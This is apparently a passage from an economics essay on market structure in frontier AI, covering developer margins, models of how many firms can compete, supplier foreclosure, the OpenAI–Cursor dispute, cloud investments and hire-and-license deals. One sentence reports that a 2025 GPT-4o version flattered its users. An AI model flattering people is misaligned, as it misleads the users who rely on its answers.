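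A lag of four to eight months would be short for a railway or a drug patent, but in AI it can be long enough to earn back a great deal of spending. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded the cost of computing for paying customers by $13.9 billion, or about $2.3 billion a month. At that rate, it took less than three months to cover six months of training, research and internal use, excluding salaries and other expenses. Goldstein and Salib regard such a temporary advantage as healthy and compare it to a patent, which rewards an inventor with a monopoly that expires.

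### What has happened to prices

AI prices have fallen steeply. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of GPT-4 output by 92 per cent in under 20 months. Goldstein and Salib compare o3, which cost $10 per million input tokens, with the more capable GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025 at $1.25. They date o3 to January 2025, but Epoch AI dates its release to April, and if that is right the eightfold fall was even faster. The price per token overstates customers' savings if the newer model uses more tokens to finish a job.

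Falling prices alone don't rule out market power, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs collapse. The gap between price and marginal cost is a better test. In 2024, many observers thought that the leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models, according to Korinek and Vipra. That is what one would expect in a price war. But Anthropic's figures for early 2026 show revenue nearly seven times the cost of the computing that served its paying customers.

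That comparison leaves out some costs that rise with sales, such as customer support and payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Even if including them doubled the marginal cost, Anthropic would keep 71 cents of each dollar of revenue to pay for everything else. Many customers paid Anthropic's prices even though cheap alternatives existed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a thirtieth of the cost. The newer open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

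One explanation is that the earlier followers did well in tests but badly at work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable tasks, which is surely an exaggeration. They add that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from mid-2026, can do many of the coding and agent jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If they are right, Anthropic's margin should shrink from the second half of 2026.

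Goldstein and Salib imagine four leading companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion of revenue and a profit of about 1 per cent, because competition holds prices barely above the marginal cost of energy and computing. Each company would have to pay for training out of its profit of about $100 billion a year or go back to investors. Korinek and Vipra mention that a simple extrapolation of past spending leads to trillion-dollar models by about 2030. That extrapolation is fragile, but companies with margins of 1 per cent would find it hard to fund a costly race at the frontier for long.

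### Data, researchers and chips

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the first company to market gets data from its customers before any rival can, and so improves its product faster. Goldstein and Salib answer that user data no longer does much to improve models. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For this, developers need simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic checks, called environments, more than records of customers' chats. Giving users' preferences too much weight can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o flattered its users.

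The two sides disagree less about data than their conclusions suggest. Korinek and Vipra accepted in 2024 that user data was not the main source of better quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a firm with less data can catch up if the value of extra data declines quickly enough. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) calls competition authorities' fears about data overstated and warns that early intervention could harm innovation.

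But if environments replace user data, a developer has to pay engineers to build them, and that cost is the same however many customers it has. This adds to the fixed cost that Goldstein and Salib elsewhere call small. User data could also become important again. They concede that an AI system learning an electrician's trade might have to learn on real jobs, by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. Similarly, the projects of a coding agent's users already show whether its code works. The developer with the most customers would have the most such results to learn from, if those customers allowed it.

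Scarce chips and researchers limit entry in a different way. Scarcity raises input prices for every firm, which does not by itself let one firm supply the market more cheaply than two, but it favours a few large firms because the inputs work best in large blocks. One firm with a hundred thousand chips can do a very large training run, while ten firms with ten thousand each can only do small ones. Korinek and Vipra describe a similar effect among researchers, who want to work where the computing power is and get more done alongside each other. A newcomer must pay extra to hire them away. Goldstein and Salib mention reports that Meta offered engineers $100 million each.

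Korinek and Vipra treat chips as a separate market, which they agree seems more concentrated than the market for models. As evidence that new firms can enter the model market, they point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which in 2017 had the money, the data centres and the design behind today's language models. They add that xAI reached third place in a widely used ranking 17 months after it was founded. They write that the barrier is low for someone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", but in practice that describes very few people.

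### How many firms a market can hold

A market can have few firms without being a natural monopoly, as the standard Cournot model shows. In this model, each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. The model fits AI reasonably well because developers commit to computing capacity a year or more ahead.

Suppose that customers spend a fixed total S each year whatever the price, and that n identical firms share the market. If a firm raises total output by 1 per cent, the price drops by 1 per cent, and the firm loses that much on everything it already sells. A firm with a large share therefore holds back more than a firm with a small one. The calculation gives a simple result: each firm keeps a fraction 1/n of the price above its marginal cost. Since each firm's sales are S/n, it has S/n² left to pay its fixed cost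 F. New firms enter as long as S/n² exceeds F, and they stop when the two are equal:

n = √(S/F)

With annual sales of $100 billion, the result depends on the fixed cost as follows.

| Fixed cost per firm, $ billion a year | Number of firms | Share of price above marginal cost | Sales per firm, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 20 |
| 25 | 2 | 50% | 50 |

Because of the square root, the number of firms grows slowly. For a market to support four firms instead of two, it must quadruple in size while the fixed cost stays the same. If the fixed cost also quadruples, there is still room for only two. Korinek and Vipra make the same point without the formula, arguing that rising investment requirements reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, while better models enlarge the market. They don't know whether investment requirements or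 the market will grow faster.

In the model's first row, ten firms together spend $10 billion on fixed costs where one firm would spend $1 billion. Costs are subadditive throughout, so the market is a natural monopoly by the strict definition, yet it supports ten competitors with low margins. This resolves part of the dispute, since Narechania and Sitaraman can be right about the cost structure while Goldstein and Salib are right that it needn't end in monopoly.

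The number of firms also depends on how hard they compete on price. If their products are identical and each firm can serve any number of customers, a price war leaves them no money to cover the fixed cost, and only one survives. If customers have lasting preferences, more firms can survive than the formula predicts. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people like Claude's manner better than ChatGPT's, and that others may pay for both because each is better at some things.

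Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of the model, in which each firm's fixed costs are 1/n of its revenue, where n is the number of firms. Anthropic's fixed costs of $5.93 billion were 36 per cent of its revenue, which corresponds to slightly fewer than three firms. Counting salaries as fixed costs would lower the number of firms. The estimate uses half a year of one company's accounts in a market that is still growing fast, and the model assumes that all firms are alike. Even so, the figures fit a market with room for two or three developers of Anthropic's size rather than ten.

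### When firms compete on quality

The formula treats the fixed cost of a frontier model as given, but developers choose how much to spend. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished sunk costs that every entrant must pay, such as the price of a basic factory, from endogenous sunk costs, which firms choose to take on to make customers want their products more. Advertising and research are the main examples of endogenous sunk costs.

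Suppose a better model would win its developer an extra 2 per cent of the market. That share is worth $2 billion in annual sales in a $100 billion market and $20 billion in a $1 trillion market. In the larger market, the developer will spend much more to get the improvement, and its rivals must respond or lose customers. If this competition raises each firm's fixed cost to 4 per cent of the market, the number of firms is √(S/(0.04S)), which is five whatever the market's size, S. Market growth then leads to bigger budgets without making room for more firms.

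How many firms remain depends on how expensive quality is. Let β be the percentage by which a firm must raise its fixed cost to make its product 1 per cent more valuable to customers. In a simple version of Sutton's model, free entry leads to

n + 1/n − 2 = β/2

Market size does not appear in the equation. A β of 4 supports three or four firms, and a β of 10 supports about seven. When the cost of quality rises quickly, firms gain little by outspending their rivals, so more of them can keep up.

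If doubling a model's performance takes about a thousand times the spending, β in Goldstein and Salib's power law is about 10. At that value the power law works against concentration, as they say, but it leaves room for only perhaps seven frontier developers.

Customers may also place a disproportionately high value on a small gain in test scores. An agent that must complete 100 steps without a mistake finishes 13 per cent of its jobs if it has a 2 per cent chance of error at each step, and 37 per cent if that chance is 1 per cent, so halving the error rate nearly triples the number of jobs completed. If halving the error rate requires a thousand times the spending, β falls to about 7 and the number of firms to about five. As customers hand over longer tasks, a slightly better model becomes worth more and fewer frontier developers can survive.

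Sutton tested his theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, larger national markets tended to be less concentrated, but in those with heavy advertising, concentration could stay high even in the largest markets. Training budgets in AI have behaved like advertising budgets in the second group. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, even though better methods were lowering the cost of reaching any given level of capability. Developers put the savings, and additional money, into new models.

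Sutton's argument concerns firms that compete for the same customers on quality. It allows for many other firms that sell older capabilities cheaply, like the dozens of developers behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier performance within a year. A company that only needs last year's capability therefore has many suppliers.

### When AI speeds up AI research

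Korinek and Vipra raise the possibility that a lead in AI could grow because developers use their own models to write code and do research. When they wrote, Google had recently announced that AI produced more than 25 per cent of its new code. If the leader's internal model is better than its rivals', the leader may build the next one faster, and then the one after that. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its owner ends up with a large monopoly. Railways and social media offer no close parallel.

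But faster research does not necessarily lengthen a lead. If a developer's rate of progress depends only on how capable its current model is, a follower goes through the same stages as the leader at the same speed. A four-month lag then stays at four months, however fast both accelerate.

A four-month lead matters more as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every year, the leader's model is 26 per cent more capable than the follower's. If it doubles every two months, the leader's model is four times as capable. Customers who barely noticed the first gap would probably notice the second. So if progress kept accelerating, a constant lag could produce a monopoly at the frontier.

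To lengthen its lead in time as well, the leader needs an advantage that the follower can't get by reaching the same stage later. The most likely one is money for chips. A large lead brings in revenue, which buys the computing power that automated researchers need to run their experiments. A developer could also keep its best research model to itself and sell only a weaker one.

Other forces shorten the lag. When a developer sells access to its best model, rivals can use it in their own research unless the terms of sale or technical limits stop them. Followers also have increasingly useful tools of their own, if Cloutier and colleagues are right about the latest open-weight models. The power law also slows the leader, since each improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power than the last. Korinek and Vipra likewise argue that the leader pulls away from the rest only if progress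 doesn't become harder too quickly.

There is little evidence so far that a lead in frontier AI reinforces itself. OpenAI was about a year ahead after it released GPT-4 but lost that lead. AI contributed little to research at the time, however, so the episode is a poor guide to the future. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by three months on average, and in 2026 it put the lag at four months. The gap in points rose from seven to eight. Both increases are consistent with a self-reinforcing lead, but they are small. AISI found that the lag in computer security narrowed over a similar period.

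These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. A self-reinforcing lead would appear first in models that a developer uses internally, possibly months before their release. Other developers could seem to keep pace with the leader's released models while falling behind the internal ones it uses for research.

Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the loop by requiring developers to share research results and by ensuring that outsiders get quick access to the leaders' best tools. They add that both measures may be unsafe. Access that helps rivals catch up would also spread any dangerous capabilities faster.

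## How cloud firms and model suppliers can squeeze rivals

Frontier developers sell access to their models to companies that build products on them, and many developers also sell such products themselves. OpenAI, for example, supplies makers of coding tools and competes with them through its own tool, Codex. Economists call a firm that works at two stages of the same supply chain vertically integrated. They call the earlier stage (here, the model) upstream and the later stage (the application) downstream.

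A vertically integrated supplier may have a reason to foreclose downstream rivals, which means denying them an input they need or worsening their access to it. It can raise the price, slow the service or cut a rival off. The same problem exists one stage further up the supply chain, where Google rents computing power to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini.

### When foreclosure pays

Foreclosure costs a model supplier the access fees that its rival pays. Suppose the supplier earns $2 a month in fees for each customer of the rival's application, and $10 a month from each customer of its own. If it cuts the rival off, it loses $2 for each of the rival's customers and gains $10 for each one who switches to its own application. Foreclosure is profitable if more than 20 per cent of them switch.

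Now suppose the rival can replace the missing model with another supplier's, and perhaps only 5 per cent of its customers move to the first supplier's application. The first supplier then gains 50 cents and loses $2 per original customer. The profit from foreclosure therefore depends heavily on whether the rival already uses several suppliers at once (multi-homing) or could easily start.

A supplier without competitors might not need foreclosure, since it could profit by charging more for access. Foreclosure makes more sense if something limits what the supplier can charge, or if the rival application threatens its main business. A coding tool that lets users switch models with one click poses such a threat because it makes models easier to replace.

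### Worse service for rivals

*The Inference Bottleneck*, an April 2026 working paper by Besanson, models a supplier that keeps selling to rivals but gives them slower responses, tighter usage limits or fewer features than its own application gets. This method is less visible than cutting rivals off.

The players are one supplier with its own application, several identical rivals that run on the supplier's model, and customers who choose among the applications. The supplier moves first. It sets an access fee and decides how good a service to give itself and its rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter. The firms in the market then choose their prices and how much work to put into their applications, and customers pick one. In this model, the supplier gives its own application better service than its rivals if

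α × m × s₁ × [(1 − s₁) + s₂] > p × ρ × η / q

where

- α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model's service, as opposed to the application maker's own work;
- m is the supplier's profit margin on its application;
- s₁ is the market share of the supplier's application, and s₂ that of each rival;
- p is the access fee;
- ρ is the probability that a rival enters;
- η is the percentage by which that probability rises when the rival's service improves by 1 per cent;
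- q is the quality of the service that rivals get.

The left side is the supplier's gain in the application market from widening the gap, and the right side is the loss of access fees as rivals leave. With invented values of 0.75 for α, 0.5 for m, 40 per cent for the supplier's application and 10 per cent for each rival, the left side is 0.105. With a fee of 0.02 and both ρ and η at 0.5, the supplier's best choice of q is about 0.064, which makes the right side 0.079. The condition holds, so the supplier gives rivals worse service.

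Multi-homing affects the condition through η, which Besanson defines broadly to cover rivals that move some or all of their requests to another supplier as well as those that close down. Routing software makes such moves easier because it can send an application's requests to different companies' models. If η doubles to 1 in the example and market shares stay the same, the right side rises to about 0.108, so the condition fails and the supplier no longer gains by favouring its own application.

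The model has only one supplier, so η must represent all competition between suppliers. It also assumes that each rival pays a flat fee however many customers it has. Real suppliers mostly charge by the token, so they lose revenue as soon as a rival shrinks, even if the rival stays in business. The model therefore understates how much revenue a supplier loses by degrading a rival's service.

Besanson also applies the model to real companies and reports a service gap of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. These numbers cannot come from the paper's own equations. With the cost parameter at the paper's value of 1, the quality of the supplier's own service equals α × m × s₁ × (1 − s₁). Because s₁ is a share, s₁ × (1 − s₁) is at most 0.25. With the paper's values for Google (0.8 for α and 0.4 for m), the quality is therefore at most 0.08, and the gap cannot be larger. The paper's baseline values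 even imply that Google would serve its rivals better than itself. Besanson presents the figures as a rough comparison of risks, not as estimates, but they are unreliable even for that. The general trade-off between customers won downstream and fees lost upstream does not depend on them.

That trade-off can differ between parts of the same company. According to Besanson, about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and from selling model access, so worsening access for all customers would endanger most of its income to help a small consumer business. Anthropic has a stronger incentive to disadvantage rivals in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools that run on Claude. Besanson found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic favoured its own tool.

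Such favouritism would be hard to detect, because a shortage of chips could produce the same symptoms as deliberate degradation. When programmers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models, which Anthropic denied. Besanson proposes testing for favouritism by sending identical requests through a company's own application and through the access it sells to outsiders, at the same time of day for several months. A lasting difference would be suspicious, although a company's own application may be faster for legitimate technical reasons.

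A supplier can also sell everyone its ordinary model and reserve a better one for itself or chosen partners. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about a dozen partners. Restricting access to a dangerous model can be sensible, but it can also keep rivals out. Besanson would presume a restriction legitimate if the company publishes its reason, includes competitors with a comparable need and sets out the conditions for wider release. Anthropic did all three, and its partners included Google and Microsoft.

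### Experience as a switching cost

Routing software lets a company redirect its requests to another model quickly, but what its staff know about the old model is harder to transfer. They have learned where it fails and written instructions and tests to suit it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this experience protects an established developer.

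Their economic model has two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer sets a fee and decides how open to make its AI model. Openness means the information, tools and rights the developer provides for adapting the model, so releasing the weights is only one form of it. A customer then adapts the model for its own product and learns from using it. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing model, and the customer either stays with the incumbent or switches.

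Suppose adapting an unfamiliar model costs the customer 10, while experience reduces the cost of continuing with the incumbent's model to 4. At equal fees and quality, the newcomer has a disadvantage of 6. If the incumbent has published tools that also work with other models, adapting the newcomer's model might cost only 7, which halves the disadvantage to 3. Openness therefore hurts the incumbent in the second period, although it helps in the first by making the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt and increasing its use.

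The incumbent's best strategy depends on how much customers learn.

| Strategy | How much customers learn | Fee | Openness | What the customer does later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Little | High | Full | Switches |
| Defend | More | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Dominate | A great deal | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | Stays |

When customers learn little from using the model, keeping them is not worthwhile, so the incumbent developer opens its model fully and earns what it can before they leave. When they learn more, it restricts openness to keep them. When they learn a great deal, it charges a low fee to encourage heavy use, and the experience they gain keeps them even though the model is more open. A developer may therefore open its model either because it expects to lose its customers or because it is confident of keeping them.

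In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a law that required full openness could backfire. An incumbent that had charged a low fee to keep its customers would lose them anyway, so it would raise the fee and earn more from them while they stayed. They call the result an openness trap if the harm in the first period exceeds the benefit of easier switching in the second. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to another AI model.

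The model has not been tested on developers' actual choices. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. Xu and colleagues mention this as an example of changing openness. It looks like a move from Harvest to Defend, but Meta could have had other reasons, such as the new model's cost or worries about misuse.

### OpenAI and Cursor

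OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor, a tool in which programmers write code with the help of several companies' models, after a rival bought Cursor's parent company. SpaceX obtained an option to buy the parent company for $60 billion in April 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. The purchase closed on 14 August and made Cursor a sister company of xAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply future models, including Astra, its most capable.

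OpenAI cited trust as its reason for deciding to pull its models from Cursor. It wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Musk admitted that xAI had trained its models on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Cursor's new owner therefore had a record of training on OpenAI's outputs and a reason to do it again.

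The market research firm IDC (2026) thought OpenAI's decision to end Cursor's access to its models gave it a competitive advantage, because it removed a leading alternative to Codex for people who wanted to code with those models. But cutting Cursor off looks unprofitable in the short run. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Most users would have noticed little, and the rest could have chosen another model inside Cursor. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, even though Claude Code competes with Cursor. OpenAI may still have had a longer-term motive, since Cursor makes it easy to switch between companies' models.

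Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering a personal access key. This option fits neither explanation perfectly, because OpenAI's outputs would still have passed through a program that SpaceX owned, and determined users could have stayed with Codex's rival. But Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that the service was poorer this way, because some of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies.

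The dispute may also have been a negotiation. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel only within a limited period after a change of ownership, so it had to give notice or lose that right. Giving notice put pressure on SpaceX and left 11 weeks to agree on new terms.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access. On 2 December, the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models' outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

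OpenAI ended up supplying Cursor with a better model than before, so it probably did not plan to weaken Cursor permanently. The new protections are consistent with OpenAI's stated worry and the timing with a negotiation, and both explanations could be true. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI, but nothing confirms them.

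A supplier's threat can make customers wary of depending on it, even if the supplier later withdraws the threat. European law offers them little help, because its rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those the provider drops, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

SpaceX could now cause the opposite problem by steering Grok Build's users away from outside models and towards Grok. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a merger between a developer and its customer can benefit users if learning is strong, because the customer no longer pays the developer a fee and the merged company invests more in adapting the model, but if learning is weak, the merger can hurt users by tying the product to one model. SpaceX has not steered users towards Grok so far, and Grok Build says it will keep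 supporting other companies' models.

### Investment from cloud companies

Developers depend on cloud companies for computing power, and some of these companies also invest in them. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a report on three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, and in some cases exclusivity and a say in certain decisions. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

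When a cloud company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its cloud, the investment costs the company less than it appears to. Suppose the company invests $4 billion, the developer must spend $3 billion of it on the company's cloud, and providing the service costs $1.5 billion. The cloud company has paid a net $2.5 billion for shares worth $4 billion, while an ordinary investor would have paid the full price. The saving disappears if the cloud company could have rented the same chips to someone else for $3 billion.

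Revenue shares affect competition more directly. If a developer gives its cloud provider 20 per cent of its revenue and spends $4 on computing for each million tokens, it must charge at least $5 to break even. A cloud company with its own model and the same computing cost could charge as little as $4. An exclusive contract also prevents the developer from looking for a cheaper cloud.

The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for other developers to get chips and skilled engineers, make it costlier for the partnered developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies confidential information about their partners' technology and business. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

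The exclusivity terms have since weakened. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft gave up that right in the restructuring of October 2025, but OpenAI committed at the same time to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By August 2026, customers could also reach OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and offers Claude in its office software, according to Besanson.

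### Whether competition among suppliers solves the problem

One objection to the whole worry about foreclosure is that suppliers compete too, and these changes support it. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. If one cloud company treats a developer badly, another can win the developer's business.

In early 2026, Anthropic could not keep up with demand for Claude and tightened its usage limits. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then rented data-centre capacity from SpaceX, whose chief executive had called it "evil" less than three months earlier, and loosened the limits at once. Clubic puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Refusing Anthropic might have helped SpaceX's own model, Grok, but the benefit would probably have been worth less than the rent.

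Nvidia has even less reason to shut out or disadvantage particular developers, because it earns its money from chips and benefits when many developers compete to buy them. It can still charge everyone high prices, but that is a different problem from treating some developers worse than others.

Competition among suppliers protects developers less during a shortage. Refusing Anthropic would cost SpaceX the full $15 billion only if the chips then stood idle. If another customer would pay nearly as much for them, which is more likely in a shortage, SpaceX could drop Anthropic and lose very little. But Anthropic would struggle to find a replacement, because large buyers reserve capacity a year or more ahead and moving to a different kind of chip means rewriting software.

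Large developers can protect themselves by spreading their work over several suppliers, but small ones may not have enough work to spread. Reflection, a start-up that builds open-weight models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). After the first three months, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Reflection can then leave for a better offer, but SpaceX, which owns a competitor, can cut off its computing power just as quickly.

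## Which new developers lasted and which were absorbed

A new developer needs computing power, money and a way to reach customers. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had some of each, yet in 2024 larger companies hired away their leaders without buying the firms. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were still training models in late 2026.

### Three companies that lost their teams

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the investor Reid Hoffman launched Inflection in 2022. Its chatbot, Pi, offered relaxed and supportive conversation, and the company's backers included Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates, according to Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026). Inflection raised about $1.3 billion in 2023, according to *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (2026) from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. In March 2024, Microsoft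 hired Suleyman and most of the staff. It paid Inflection $620 million for a licence to its models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

David Luan, who had run research and engineering at OpenAI, co-founded Adept in 2022 to build agents that operate software for their users. Adept had raised over $410 million by June 2024, according to ThePrint (2024). That month, Amazon licensed its technology and hired Luan, several other founders and about two-thirds of the staff. Adept explained that general AI would have required too much fundraising, according to Neowin's *Amazon poaches co-founders from agentic AI firm Adept*. GeekWire found from LinkedIn profiles that four of the five founders Amazon hired had left within two years.

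Unlike Inflection, Character.AI had many users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to found it in 2021, after Google hesitated to release a chatbot they had worked on. In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired both founders and some of their researchers. Character.AI then stopped developing new models, according to CzechCrunch's *Dá se přežít, když vás 2x vysají obři*.

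Character.AI kept an app whose users cost more than they brought in. Between January and August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. Families had also sued the company, claiming that its chatbots drove their children to suicide or self-harm. Disney hired its chief executive, and in October the company filed for bankruptcy.

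In December, Character.AI agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to sell Disney a technology licence for $20 million, both subject to a judge's approval, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The app's buyer will keep it running, according to Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney has offered jobs to 66 Character.AI employees and plans to pay them a total of $60 million a year, which is more than the two sales together bring in.

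### How a company can outlive its team

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer acquires a company's shares, along with its contracts, debts and lawsuits. In a hire-and-license deal, the buyer pays the company for a licence, and the staff resign and join the buyer. The company can pass the fee on to its investors. Because the licence is non-exclusive, the company can also keep using its own models and serving its customers.

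The remaining company falls behind within a few months, as rivals release better models and the people who would have built its next one work elsewhere. Hiring a second team would take new money, and investors who have just got their money back have little reason to supply it. Inflection has raised no new funding since the Microsoft deal. By August 2026 it had about 60 employees and worked mostly for business customers, although it still develops Pi.

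The buyer leaves most of the company's liabilities behind but may still face some. The families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle several of the cases in early 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

### What competition authorities did

US law requires companies to notify the authorities of mergers above a size threshold, which is $133.9 million in 2026. A deal that consists of job offers and a licence may not count as a merger for this purpose, even when it costs $2.7 billion. The authorities can still investigate such a deal, as FTC commissioner Mark Meador said in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The FTC's chairman said the same week that the agency was beginning to examine whether these deals evade merger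 review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

The FTC reportedly looked at the Adept deal, and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into Google's deal with Character.AI, according to Ferra.ru's *Минюст США начал антимонопольную проверку сделки Google с Character. AI*. Neither inquiry stopped a deal. In a letter to both agencies, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal complained that three more deals had followed since mid-2024, in which Meta, Google and Nvidia hired leaders of Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq, respectively.

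The *Summary of phase 1 decision* from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treats Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, because the test in British law is whether a business activity has moved, regardless of what happens to the legal entity. Microsoft had acquired the team, its know-how and the right to use Inflection's technology, so it could continue Inflection's plans itself. The CMA added that hiring a team might count as a merger even without a licence.

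It then cleared the deal. Pi was about as capable as its competitors, but Inflection had a very small share of visits to chatbot websites and had failed to increase or hold its user numbers. Competitors did not see Pi as a serious constraint and could have copied its features. This reasoning depends on Inflection's weakness with customers, so it would not automatically justify clearing a similar deal with a company as popular as Character.AI.

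An authority that wants to block such a deal must predict what the start-up would have become. NAAG argues that US merger law already allows such predictions, since it prohibits acquisitions that will probably reduce competition. The Supreme Court once let a coal merger stand because the acquired company's past output overstated its ability to compete. Conversely, low sales could understate the strength of a start-up with a good research team. Even a successful challenge might come too late, because a court that orders a company to sell shares still can't order engineers to return to their old jobs.

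Stricter review of ordinary takeovers may also encourage hire-and-license deals. In spring 2026, Microsoft considered buying Cursor but backed away because some inside the company feared that regulators would object, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Microsoft eyeing startup deals for life after OpenAI*. Licensing Cursor's technology and hiring its staff would have carried less of that risk.

### The developers that lasted

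Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $124 million that May. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and a run rate of $10 billion at the end of 2025. Most of this revenue came from businesses, including Pfizer and United Airlines, and from programmers who used Claude Code. Anthropic also reaches companies through more than 100 partners, such as the consultancy Accenture, according to *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

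These customers made it much easier to raise money. Anthropic's last private round brought in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the company's run rate was $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*.

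Like Inflection, Anthropic had cloud companies among its investors, but two of them, Amazon and Google, competed to supply it. That probably made it harder for either to absorb the company. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the board asked Amodei to become OpenAI's chief executive or to merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined both.

xAI relied on Elon Musk's money, its own data centres and the audience of his social network, X. It has lasted as a developer but not as an independent company, since SpaceX now owns it. SpaceX has so much computing power that it rents some even to Google, according to International Business Times UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026). The purchase differs from the deals of 2024 because the company, its products and its remaining staff moved together. Even so, Anthropic hired one of xAI's co-founders.

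DeepSeek could afford to give its models away because its parent, High-Flyer, supplied the money and chips. Mistral reached customers by offering open-weight models and by focusing early on privacy and on adapting models to particular trades. It has also worked with Microsoft, but the CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over it, according to the law firm Weil. Material influence is the lowest degree of control that can bring a deal under British merger law.

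### The new laboratories

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would not release a product until it had built a safe superintelligence. The company therefore depends entirely on investors who are willing to wait. His co-founder Daniel Gross has since left for Meta.

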